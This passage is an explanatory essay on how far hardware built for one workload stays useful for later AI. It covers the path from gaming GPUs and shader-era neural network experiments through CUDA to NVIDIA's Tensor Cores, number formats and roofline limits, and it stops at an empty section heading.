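# Whether Hardware Built for One Workload Carries Over to Later AI

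## What does it mean for hardware to carry over from one workload to another?

Machine learning runs on accelerators, chips that do one class of computation much faster than a general-purpose processor. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) estimates that a next-generation chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, not counting the factory. A workload is the kind of computation a machine has to do, such as drawing game images or training a language model. Because of the time and money involved, companies have to commit to a current workload, and then the algorithms change. Carry-over is the share of an investment's usefulness for one workload that remains for a later one.

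AlexNet, an image-recognition network, shows why that share is hard to state. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, which had 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). They trained it in five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards. The GTX 580 was a consumer card for video games, and TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists its price as $499 on its release in November 2010. Its main chip was a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many calculations at once and was first made to draw images. Nobody trains a leading model on such cards today. NVIDIA, which designed the GTX 580, bases a training projection for its current systems on a model with 10 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, just holding that model would take more than 6,000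 cards like AlexNet's.

Whether hardware carries over matters to AI forecasters because it affects whether machines for a new algorithm would already exist, which they call a compute overhang. People weighing a pause in AI development need to know what the machines would be worth when the pause ended, and whoever pays for a data centre has to guess how many years of useful work the chips will do.

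### Four layers of investment

"Hardware" covers several investments that age at different rates. The most concrete is the installed chips. A GTX 580's circuits and memory are fixed when it is made, and later discoveries can't add to them.

Chip designs last longer than individual chips because engineers copy and amend them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces one basic design, a chip made of many groups of similar processing cores, from 2006 to the present. NVIDIA added 16-bit arithmetic to those cores in 2016. In 2017 it put matrix units, branded Tensor Cores, beside them to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A card from 2010 shares the basic design of current chips but has neither addition.

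Software is a separate layer. NVIDIA's programming system, CUDA, includes a language, a compiler and libraries, and works across many generations of chips. The kernels underneath are small programs that each do one operation on an accelerator, and programmers usually tune them for one generation. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to write their own kernels for AlexNet.

The last layer is the factories and their supply chains. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the GTX 580's chip on a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, that TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 1536 MB Review* lists as 40 nm. TSMC still makes NVIDIA's chips, but on far newer nodes, so the firm and its skills carried over to AI while the 40 nm production line did not. Today's AI chips also depend on suppliers that the gaming card did not need. They use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks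 of memory chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory stacks so closely that they work almost as one.

### Three senses of carrying over

In the weakest sense, hardware carries over if it can run the new workload and give the right answer, however long that takes. This depends mostly on whether the chip is programmable and has enough memory. An ASIC, a chip designed for one application, may not meet even this standard.

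Running a workload at competitive cost is a much stricter standard than merely running it. Old hardware meets this standard if a unit of work costs about the same on it as on a new machine, counting electricity and space, so a chip that works perfectly can still fail.

Hardware can also carry over in a historical sense, by speeding up the development of what came later. There is a strong case that the GTX 580 did this, regardless of its resale value. This sense is the hardest to measure because it requires a guess about what would have happened without the card, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. Hooker's essay raises a further difficulty, the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea tends to win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. One example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that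 runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's AI accelerators).

If Hooker is right, hardware has carried over partly because researchers kept the algorithms that suited the chips they had. Past carry-over would then be weaker evidence that existing chips will suit a future algorithm that succeeds for other reasons.

### What an AI chip spends its time on

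Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs are good, and inference is the use of the finished network. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, because a typical layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of parameters. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M·N·K multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2·M·N·K operations.

No entry of the result depends on any other entry, so thousands of circuits can work on them in parallel, meaning at the same time. In serial work, each step needs the result of the step before. Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a program limits how much a parallel computer can speed it up. If 5% of the running time is serial, extra circuits can't make the program more than 20 times faster.

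*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) separates language model inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, much as in training. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. GPUs and TPUs handle prefill well and decode poorly. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, wrote that no GPU or TPU had yet been "designed solely for LLM inference".

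A chip's speed on a workload also depends on the number format the workload needs. FP64 gives each number 64 bits, or eight bytes, and FP32 gives it four bytes. FP16 and BF16 both use two bytes but divide them differently between range and precision. FP8 uses one byte and FP4 uses half a byte. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, and neural networks work with them far better than most physical simulations do. A chip can therefore be very fast for neural networks and ordinary for simulations. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format for training, 4,000 trillion in BF16 and 33 trillion in FP64. Its 2022 GPU, the H100, is rated at 34 trillion in FP64, or 67 trillion with its Tensor Cores. By these ratings, a simulation that needs FP64 gains no arithmetic speed from the newer chip.

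Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip. Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two graphics cards because it was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, often determines how fast a model runs once it fits.

### The roofline rule

A simple rule connects these quantities. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed it for the multicore processors of the time, and chip designers still use it:

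attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves from memory. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the crossover intensity. A program below the crossover is memory-bound, and some of the chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle waiting for data. A program above it is compute-bound and can in principle keep them all busy.

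Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two AMD processors that fit the same socket and so had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the arithmetic rate, which moved the crossover from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Programs that did fewer than one operation per byte would gain nothing from the upgrade.

The H100 is a more current example. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. *All About Rooflines*, in *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), a guide written at Google DeepMind, explains that the chip reaches that operation rate only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. Otherwise the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion operations per second, which puts the crossover near 295 operations per byte.

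Suppose the chip has two jobs. The first is to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, an example from NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. The second is to generate one token for one user with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model whose parameters take up 16.06 GB. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, and it uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. It also reads about 0.3 GB of stored results from the conversation so far.

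| | Large matrix product | One token for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | about 16 billion |
| Bytes moved | 0.4 GB | 16.3 GB |
| Arithmetic intensity | 2,730 | about 1 |
| Time needed for arithmetic | 1.11 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Time needed for memory | 0.12 ms | 4.88 ms |
| Attainable share of peak arithmetic rate | 100% | about 0.3% |

On the same chip and with the same number format, the matrix product can use all of the arithmetic capacity, while generating text for one user leaves more than 99% of it idle. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts single-token decode at one to two operations per byte moved from memory, so this low utilization is a general feature of the task.

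The roofline is an upper bound on performance, and real programs can fall well short of it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed this job on an H100 and got 16.13 ms per token, more than three times the 4.88 ms floor. The same job took 69.93 ms on the L4, a cheaper NVIDIA chip, so the H100 was only 4.3 times faster despite having eleven times the bandwidth. Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the host processor spends launching hundreds of small kernels for every token. That seems to explain at most part of it, because when Chen replaced the separate launches with one recorded sequence, a similar model ran 1.26 times faster on the H100 but still took more than twice its own floor.

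How much of the L4's capability was usable also depended on the software. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut memory traffic to about a quarter. With a kernel originally tuned for an older generation of chips, Chen saw the time per token fall only from 62 to 45 ms. A kernel tuned for the L4's generation brought it down to 17 ms.

### Why fit can change

A program's intensity depends on how people run it. If an operator serves many users together, the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to all of their tokens, so for 16-bit matrix products the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. How To Scale Your Model puts the H100's crossover from being limited by memory bandwidth to being limited by computation at about 298 tokens. Batching helps less with the stored results of each conversation, because users do not share them, and it does not help a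 robot that runs a model only for its own use.

A change of algorithm can also change a workload's arithmetic intensity. Ma and Patterson list six recent trends in language models, and only diffusion mainly raises the demand for arithmetic; the other five strain memory. Diffusion models generate all the tokens of an answer together and then refine them over several rounds. A switch to diffusion would make use of the arithmetic units that single-user decode leaves idle on today's chips.

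Chips also differ in their balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth, even within one company's range. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on a new form of attention (the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones), compares two NVIDIA chips. The H800 has a crossover of about 295. The export-restricted H20-3e has more bandwidth and about a seventh of the arithmetic, so its crossover is about 31. A program tuned to the H800's balance is limited by arithmetic on the H20-3e and leaves memory bandwidth unused, whereas the usual limit is memory bandwidth.

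Over the long run, GPUs' arithmetic rates have grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011) lists that GPU's peak as 1,581 billion operations per second. With 192 GB/s of bandwidth, its crossover was about 8 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. The trend is not uniform across number formats. Rubin's crossover is back down to about 208 in BF16, but in FP8, which gets more of its circuits, it is about 910, up from about 590 on the H100.

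An old chip therefore loses its value faster for some workloads than for others. Peak speed per watt is a crude proxy for running cost. By that measure, the H100 is about 220 times better than the GTX 580 gaming card at arithmetic, partly because it uses a shorter number format, but only about 6 times better in memory bandwidth. This makes the GTX 580 impractical for large matrix products, and so for most training. It is also a poor choice for generating text for a single user with a model small enough to fit in its memory, but there the gap is much smaller.

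## How did chips made for video games come to train neural networks?

The GTX 580 could train AlexNet because chip makers had spent the previous decade making graphics chips programmable. They made most of the changes for games, but NVIDIA made a few for scientists, long before scientists bought enough chips to cover the cost.

### From fixed pipelines to shaders

Games build each scene from many triangles. To draw them, a graphics chip calculates where each corner, or vertex, falls on the screen and how the light strikes it. It then finds the pixels each triangle covers, colours them using stored images called textures, and combines the results into a picture. In *The NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GPU*, Lindholm and Oberman (2007) describe this sequence as a pipeline whose stages each had dedicated hardware for 20 years.

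NVIDIA's GeForce 256, launched in 1999 as the first "GPU", had this kind of fixed pipeline. It took over the geometry calculations from the PC's main processor and fed four pixel pipelines, each able to apply one texture at a time (Peddie, 2025, *The Evolution of Shaders*). Games needed this because the main processor was too slow for detailed 3D scenes. Other users got very little from it because programmers could choose among the chip's built-in operations but could not add new ones.

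In February 2001, NVIDIA introduced the GeForce 3, its first GPU with programmable shaders. A shader is a small program that the chip runs once for every vertex or every pixel. Game developers wanted shaders to create their own surface effects, and they soon wanted longer programs. According to Lindholm and Oberman, the limit for a pixel shader rose from 12 instructions under DirectX 8, Microsoft's graphics interface for games, to 96 and later 512 under DirectX 9, and about 65,000 under DirectX 10. Shaders also let people outside game development use a cheap consumer chip to run their own arithmetic on many pixels in parallel.

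In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, NVIDIA's chief executive recalls that researchers working on other kinds of parallel processor discovered the company because it gave its shaders standard 32-bit arithmetic. The change let them take software they had written for ordinary processors and try it on a GPU.

### Drawing a neural network

Researchers still had no direct way to run a calculation on a GPU, so they had to write it as instructions for drawing a picture. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) explain how they did this for a network that detected text in images.

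To multiply a layer's parameters by its inputs, Oh and Jung stored both matrices as textures, with numbers in place of colours, and had the chip draw one rectangle that filled the screen. They labelled each corner of the rectangle with a row of the parameter texture and a column of the input texture. The chip filled in the labels between the corners, as it would when stretching an image over a surface in a game, so the pixel in row *i* and column *j* received row *i* of the parameters and column *j* of the inputs. A pixel shader multiplied the two entry by entry, added up the products and output the total as the pixel's colour. The finished picture was the matrix product. A second drawing added a constant to each entry and applied the layer's nonlinear function, and the result became the input texture for the next layer.

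Oh and Jung's network classified each pixel from the 11 × 11 window around it. Processing one window at a time would have underused the GPU, so they collected many windows and processed them together, much as operators now batch requests to a language model.

*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) describes using a GPU to train a neural network as well as run it. The network had two layers and learned to read handwritten digits. Training it took about twenty different shaders. A shader could set the value of its own pixel but could not read the values being calculated for neighbouring pixels, so adding up a long row of numbers took a series of drawings, each of which shortened the row.

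Moving data was another obstacle. The link between the main processor and the graphics card carried 1 GB/s to the card and far less in the other direction, so Steinkraus and colleagues kept the parameters on the card and sent only training images across. Even so, the network needed at least 300 units in its middle layer before it did enough arithmetic on each number to make up for the slow link. They had already ruled out several other machine-learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, because these needed too much memory access.

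The precision of a chip's arithmetic also mattered. A card from ATI, then NVIDIA's main rival in graphics, calculated with 24-bit numbers. Training makes many tiny corrections to each parameter, and 24-bit arithmetic lost so much of these corrections that the trained network made about twice as many errors. NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32-bit numbers and matched the accuracy of an ordinary processor. Neither company published enough about its chips' caches for outsiders to tune their programs properly.

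*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) extended the method to convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. Such networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position in an image, and the researchers rearranged that work into matrix products. According to a summary by OpenGenus, the chips had two further handicaps: each drawing added a fixed delay, however little it calculated, and there were no basic instructions for loops or branches.

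Steinkraus and colleagues accepted these difficulties because they thought dedicated machine-learning hardware was worse, and one of them had been through several such projects. They wrote that it "most often ends up in disaster", because it was expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and each new generation ran the old code faster, so they concluded that their system faced "no risk of obsolescence". They were right to choose gaming GPUs, but their shader code was soon outdated, because within two years NVIDIA offered a much easier way to program the chips.

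### The 2006 design and CUDA

In November 2006 NVIDIA released the GeForce 8800 GTX. Its chip, the G80, had a unified shader design, which replaced the separate vertex and pixel units with 128 identical processors that could do either job.

Games benefited from a unified design, in which the same units process both vertices and pixels. A scene full of detailed objects has many vertices, while one with a few large, elaborately lit surfaces needs mostly pixel work. With separate units, one group sits idle while the other holds up the pipeline. Lindholm and Oberman illustrated the problem with *Company of Heroes*, a war game in which the balance shifted from scene to scene. DirectX 10 also introduced a third type of shader, which works on whole shapes. AnandTech's *G80*, a launch review, points out that DirectX 10 made a unified design sensible but did not require one. According to Neowin, vertex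 and pixel shaders now had so much in common that separate units would have duplicated each other.

Games alone were probably enough to bring about unification. The Tech Report noted at the launch that ATI had already completed a unified design for the Xbox 360 games console.

Other parts of the G80 had more to do with scientific users. Lindholm and Oberman list "GPU compute" as a use of the processors alongside the three types of shader, and as one reason for separating the arithmetic and memory pipelines. NVIDIA also gave each group of eight processors 16 KB of shared memory, through which programs running in parallel could exchange results. This removed the restriction that had forced Steinkraus and colleagues to use several drawings to add up a row of numbers.

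CUDA, which NVIDIA first released in 2007, made these features accessible by letting programmers write in a language resembling C instead of describing their calculations in terms of triangles and textures. That same year, NVIDIA began selling the Tesla C870. *Part III*, Peddie's history of AI chips, describes it as a compute-only product with no display outputs.

Neural network researchers mostly used the gaming cards. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time, on a GeForce GTX 280. For a layer with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while an ordinary processor took more than a day. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on the card took about 20 ms, but the calculation took 0.5% of that time and data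 transfer took the rest. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to test whether an old method needed only more computing time to work well (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). They trained a plain multilayer network with what they called an "ancient algorithm" and generated new training images by distorting the originals. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 0.35% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier result, which came from a more complicated method.

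In 2012, AlexNet applied this approach to a much harder task, the ImageNet contest, in which programs classified photographs using a collection of more than a million. Programs could make five guesses per photograph, and all of AlexNet's were wrong 15.3% of the time. According to Peddie, the second-place entry's error rate was more than 10 percentage points higher.

### How large the speed-ups were

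| Year | Researchers | GPU | Task | Reported speed-up | Ordinary processor used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Oh and Jung | Radeon 9700 Pro | Running a text detector | about 20× | Not named |
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Training a digit reader | 1.3× to 3.3× | 3 GHz Pentium 4, basic program |
| 2006 | Chellapilla and colleagues | GPU with pixel shaders | Training character readers | 3.1× to 4.1× | Basic program |
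| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | GTX 280 | Training deep belief network layers | 12× to 72× | 3.16 GHz processor, tuned library |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280 | Training a digit reader | 40× | 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad |
| 2012 | Krizhevsky and colleagues | Two GTX 580s | Training AlexNet | No comparison | None |

Most of the headline figures from the shader years overstate the GPU's advantage. Steinkraus and colleagues also tried Intel's tuned mathematics library on their Pentium 4, and it made training about 2.2 times faster without a graphics card. Compared with that version, the GPU's best speed-up falls from 3.3 times to 1.5 times. The GPU was about as fast as the tuned CPU version on a medium-sized network and slower on a small one. Chellapilla and colleagues got a speed-up of 2.4 to 3.0 times from a tuned library, which makes the GPU only about a third faster than the tuned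 CPU version.

Oh and Jung's 20-fold gain is hard to judge because they do not name the processor or describe its program. In their timings, creating the textures took almost 90% of the GPU's time, and the drawing that did the mathematics took the rest.

Raina and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They ran a highly tuned library on the ordinary processor and counted data transfers in the GPU's time. Their processor had only two cores, although Intel had been selling four-core chips since 2006. Doubling the cores could at most have halved the GPU's lead, to between 6 and 36 times. The lead also depended on the type of network. The GPU was only about 10 times faster on one that divided images into overlapping patches, and so used many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

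Cireşan and colleagues acknowledge that vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, could in theory make an ordinary processor four times faster. If their comparison program did not use them, the GPU's speed advantage may have been closer to 10 times than 40. A run that took 114.5 hours on the GPU would take about 27 weeks on a processor 40 times slower, or about 7 weeks on one 10 times slower. A patient research group could have waited 7 weeks for one network, but probably not for every network it wanted to try.

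Even after these corrections, the GPU went from barely faster than a CPU in 2005 to at least several times faster by 2009. Better GPUs explain part of this change. The 8800 GTX had about 2.5 times the shader arithmetic of NVIDIA's previous top card and twice the memory bandwidth, and the GTX 280 had 240 processors, up from 128. But CPUs were improving too, so CUDA and the larger matrices in the later experiments probably contributed a good deal. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

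### What games paid for

AnandTech reported that the G80 took four years and $475 million to develop. Beyond3D's *NVIDIA G80* puts the cost at $400 million. Even the lower figure is five times the top of Hooker's cost range for a next-generation chip.

That money paid for more than making the chip more general. AnandTech attributes part of the time and expense to NVIDIA's decision to lay out the shader core by hand so that it could run at a high clock speed, which helped games as much as other programs. The chip had 681 million transistors, compared with 278 million in its predecessor. Most of the additional ones presumably did graphics work, but some did not. In an interview reposted as *10 years ago, Nvidia launched the G80-powered GeForce 8800* (2022), Jonah Alben of NVIDIA recalled that the company saw compute as a risk, partly because of the chip area it needed.

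Huang said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2026 that supporting CUDA on GeForce cards raised their cost by 50% when NVIDIA's gross margin was 35%. At that margin, a product that sells for $100 costs $65 to make. Raising the cost by half brings it to $97.50 and leaves a gross profit of $2.50. These figures fit Huang's statement that CUDA consumed the company's gross profit, if every product bore the extra cost and prices stayed the same.

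Huang's figures are one executive's recollection, almost 20 years later, of a gamble that succeeded. A 50% rise in cost is also surprisingly large for features that shared a chip with so much graphics hardware. Huang links a steep fall in NVIDIA's market value to CUDA, but the financial crisis of 2008 came soon after the launch and would have hurt the share price anyway. It is safer to conclude that CUDA was a serious expense for years. Huang says it took a decade before NVIDIA could comfortably afford it.

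Gamers were the main source of funds for CUDA, though most of them didn't want it. Peddie describes gaming as NVIDIA's biggest market in the early 2000s, and Huang says the company was selling millions of GeForce GPUs a year when it added CUDA. These accounts don't give gaming's exact share of revenue. Huang expected that gamers would neither value CUDA nor pay extra for it.

Gaming also put NVIDIA's chips in many people's computers. Huang reasoned that programmers choose the system that most people already own, so NVIDIA put CUDA on every GeForce card "whether customers use it or not". The company also wrote textbooks and taught university courses. A student with a gaming PC could then run CUDA programs, and a laboratory could build a small cluster from shop-bought parts. In a keynote speech published as NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang credits GeForce with bringing the GPU to Krizhevsky,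 Sutskever, Hinton and Ng.

### Luck or foresight?

GPUs came to be used in AI partly by luck and partly through NVIDIA's deliberate effort. Hooker calls their arrival a "hardware fluke" and neural networks an "entirely unimagined use case" for them. Huang says NVIDIA set out to become a computing company and accepted years of poor profits to do it.

The dates support Hooker on the basic design. The G80 launched in late 2006 after four years of development, so work on it began around 2002, before Oh and Jung published their experiment. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA had neural networks in mind at that point. By the time the chip went on sale, however, Steinkraus and two colleagues had trained a network on an NVIDIA card in 2005, and one of those colleagues, Ian Buck, had moved from Stanford to NVIDIA.

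There is good evidence that NVIDIA deliberately spent money to make its hardware useful for more than games. It sold a card with no display outputs, and in 2008, as Del Sozzo and colleagues record, it added hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. Many physical simulations benefited from that hardware, though games and neural networks had little use for it. NVIDIA wanted to attract scientific programmers in general, and these turned out to include neural network researchers.

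It is easier to say what would have happened without games than without CUDA, because people had already tried to build neural network machines without a consumer market. Hooker describes specialised chips and computers from the 1980s and 1990s. Those suited to neural networks were promising but short-lived, because custom chips cost too much to keep improving and had too few buyers. The failed projects that Steinkraus and colleagues complained about fit the same pattern.

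Without CUDA, GPUs would still have gained unified shaders and more arithmetic capacity, because both were useful for games. Researchers could have kept expressing neural networks as graphics operations, and Steinkraus and colleagues expected their speed-up to grow with each generation of cards. A rival programming system might have taken CUDA's place. CUDA therefore seems less essential than the games market, though it probably brought forward the move to training neural networks on GPUs by some years and opened it to many more people.

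Large networks could also be trained without GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes training a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Hooker points to a paper from the following year that reports doing the same task with a small number of GPUs. A company as rich as Google could have continued without GPUs, but a university group like Krizhevsky's could not have paid for a cluster of that size.

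The ideas behind AlexNet did not come from games or the bet on scientific computing. According to Hooker, researchers had worked out its main training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Other people had collected and labelled the ImageNet photographs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote the GPU kernels. NVIDIA began adding circuits designed for neural networks only after AlexNet showed there was a market for them.

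## How much of the graphics chip did AI replace over the next decade?

Kepler, the data-centre design that NVIDIA released in 2012, had no circuits made for neural networks. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, recalled in his lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that the company designed Kepler for graphics, which needed FP32, and for scientific computing, which needed FP64. Neural networks ran on the FP32 circuits. The K20X, a Kepler card, could do 3.94 trillion operations per second.

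The newest design on sale is Rubin. In December 2026 NVIDIA's Ian Buck announced that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks of Rubin chips a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Each rack holds 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA rates each GPU at up to 50,000 trillion operations per second. That is about 12,700 times the K20X's speed, but Rubin's figure is for 4-bit numbers and the K20X's is for 32-bit numbers.

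### What NVIDIA added

NVIDIA made its changes for AI in steps, a few in most generations.

| Year | Design | Main additions useful for AI | Top rated speed (trillion operations per second) | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Kepler | None | 3.94 | FP32 |
| 2014 | Maxwell | Few or none | 6.84 | FP32 |
| 2016 | Pascal | FP16 arithmetic, HBM | 21.2 | FP16 |
| 2017 | Volta | Tensor Cores | 125 | FP16 |
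| 2018 | Turing | 8-bit and 4-bit integers in Tensor Cores | 261 | 8-bit integer |
| 2020 | Ampere | BF16, sparsity, copying during arithmetic | 1,248 | 8-bit integer |
| 2022 | Hopper | FP8, a dedicated data mover | 4,000 | FP8 |
| 2024 | Blackwell | FP4, two dies per GPU, memory for Tensor Cores | 20,000 | FP4 |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Faster exponentials | 14,000 | FP4 |
| 2026 | Rubin | Larger Tensor Cores, sparsity within attention | 50,000 | FP4 |

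The speeds up to Hopper come from the slides for *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Dally (2023). From Ampere onwards, all the speeds except Blackwell Ultra's assume sparsity, meaning that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. This is why Blackwell Ultra looks slower than Blackwell.

The sources disagree about when 16-bit arithmetic arrived. In the Singapore lecture, Dally dated it to Maxwell, while Del Sozzo and colleagues date it to Pascal. Dally's chart fits the later date better, because speed less than doubled from Kepler to Maxwell and then tripled with Pascal.

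Faster arithmetic made it harder to keep the circuits supplied with data. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) explains that Tensor Cores doubled in speed with every generation while the delay in fetching data from main memory got longer. NVIDIA arranges its cores in groups, each with a small shared memory and a set of registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic circuits. On Volta, a program had to copy data from main memory into registers and then into shared memory, which took up registers that the matrix instructions needed. Ampere could copy data straight into shared memory while the arithmetic continued. Hopper added a separate circuit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, which moves a large block of data after a single request. Blackwell gave each group another 256 KB of memory reserved for Tensor Cores, as much as the group's registers hold.

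NVIDIA had also reached the limit of what it could fit on one die, or piece of silicon, because manufacturing equipment can print only a certain area at a time. Blackwell therefore puts two full-size dies in one package, which programs can use as one GPU. Some Kepler boards also had two dies, but connected them only through a fairly slow switch on the board.

Even two dies are too small for the largest models, so operators spread each model over many GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, doubled from 900 GB/s on the H100, the main Hopper chip, to 1,800 GB/s on Blackwell. In July 2026, NVIDIA described Rubin as having a 3,600 GB/s link and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but its specification table now lists 3,000 GB/s and 19.2 TB/s. Schilling reports in *Für Vera Rubin* that NVIDIA lowered its requirements for both.

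### How a Tensor Core works

A Tensor Core multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. On Volta, all three were 4 × 4. Each of the 16 numbers in the result is the sum of four products and a number from the third matrix, so the operation takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. To multiply large matrices, a program cuts them into blocks and adds the product of each pair of blocks to a running total.

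An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per instruction, and most of the energy goes into preparing for them. According to Dally's slides, fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the 16-bit multiply-add itself takes 1.5. An instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the same overhead over more operations.

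| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per multiply-add (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four-part dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 4 × 4 matrix product | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

By these figures, 64 separate multiply-adds use 2,016 picojoules, while one matrix instruction uses 140, about a fourteenth as much. The separate multiply-adds read three numbers each, or 192 in total, while the matrix instruction reads only the 48 numbers in its three 4 × 4 matrices. The real energy saving is probably somewhat smaller, because Dally counts the same overhead for every instruction, although a matrix instruction has more inputs to collect than a single multiply-add.

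Larger blocks save more, because doubling the length of a block's sides gives eight times the arithmetic for four times the data. Patel and Chen find that NVIDIA has mostly made Tensor Cores bigger instead of adding more. Volta had eight in each group of cores and Ampere had four, yet Ampere's group did twice as much arithmetic per clock cycle. Rubin doubles one dimension of the block again, so a matrix product that took four steps on Blackwell can take two. But a small matrix may fill only part of a large block and leave the rest unused.

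Volta's Tensor Cores multiplied FP16 numbers but could keep the running total in FP32, which gives long sums the extra precision they need. Hopper kept FP8 totals in about 22 bits to save circuitry. Programmers who train networks in FP8 therefore have to move the totals to the ordinary cores at regular intervals to preserve accuracy.

NVIDIA added Tensor Cores to Volta only a few months before the design went to the factory. Google had already begun using its own AI chip in early 2015. Patel and Chen take the late addition as a sign of how fast NVIDIA can change course.

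### What NVIDIA cut

Graphics circuits had little use in data centres running neural networks. TechPowerUp lists DirectX, OpenGL and Vulkan, the main interfaces games use to draw graphics, as unavailable on the H100's chip. The chip still has texture units, but only 24 of the units that write finished pixels, compared with 18,432 ordinary cores.

Graphics continued on other chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* suggests that NVIDIA began developing separate designs in parallel because graphics and computing need different things from a processor. Ampere already had this split: one of its chips had 32 FP64 cores in each group, while another had only two but more graphics hardware. Gaming cards also gained from AI work, since Turing's Tensor Cores allowed neural networks to improve game images.

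The FP64 circuits that NVIDIA added for scientists in 2008 lasted longer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP64 speed doubled about every two years on the chips with the most of these circuits. Among NVIDIA's fastest chips, it peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The H100 has 64 FP64 cores per group, while Blackwell Ultra's B300 has fewer than eight. AMD kept investing in FP64, and in 2025 it had a chip that was 63 times faster than the B300 in that format. Rubin recovers part of the loss but reaches only half the H100's best FP64 rating. Software can also imitate FP64 using shorter numbers, which reduces the loss for some users.

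NVIDIA probably made the cut to free up space on the chip. Dally's slides show that, in an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up 282. About 27 of the 8-bit multipliers would fit in the area of the 32-bit one, and a 64-bit multiplier is larger still. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that NVIDIA moved the transistors to shorter number formats because AI does not need the precision.

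NVIDIA also dropped a number format that later proved useful for AI. Turing's Tensor Cores could multiply 4-bit integers in 2018, but according to Patel and Chen, researchers took another four years to find good ways to run language models with them. By then NVIDIA had left 4-bit integers out of Hopper's new matrix instructions. It brought back 4-bit arithmetic two years later in Blackwell, but in floating-point form.

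### Where the thousandfold gain came from

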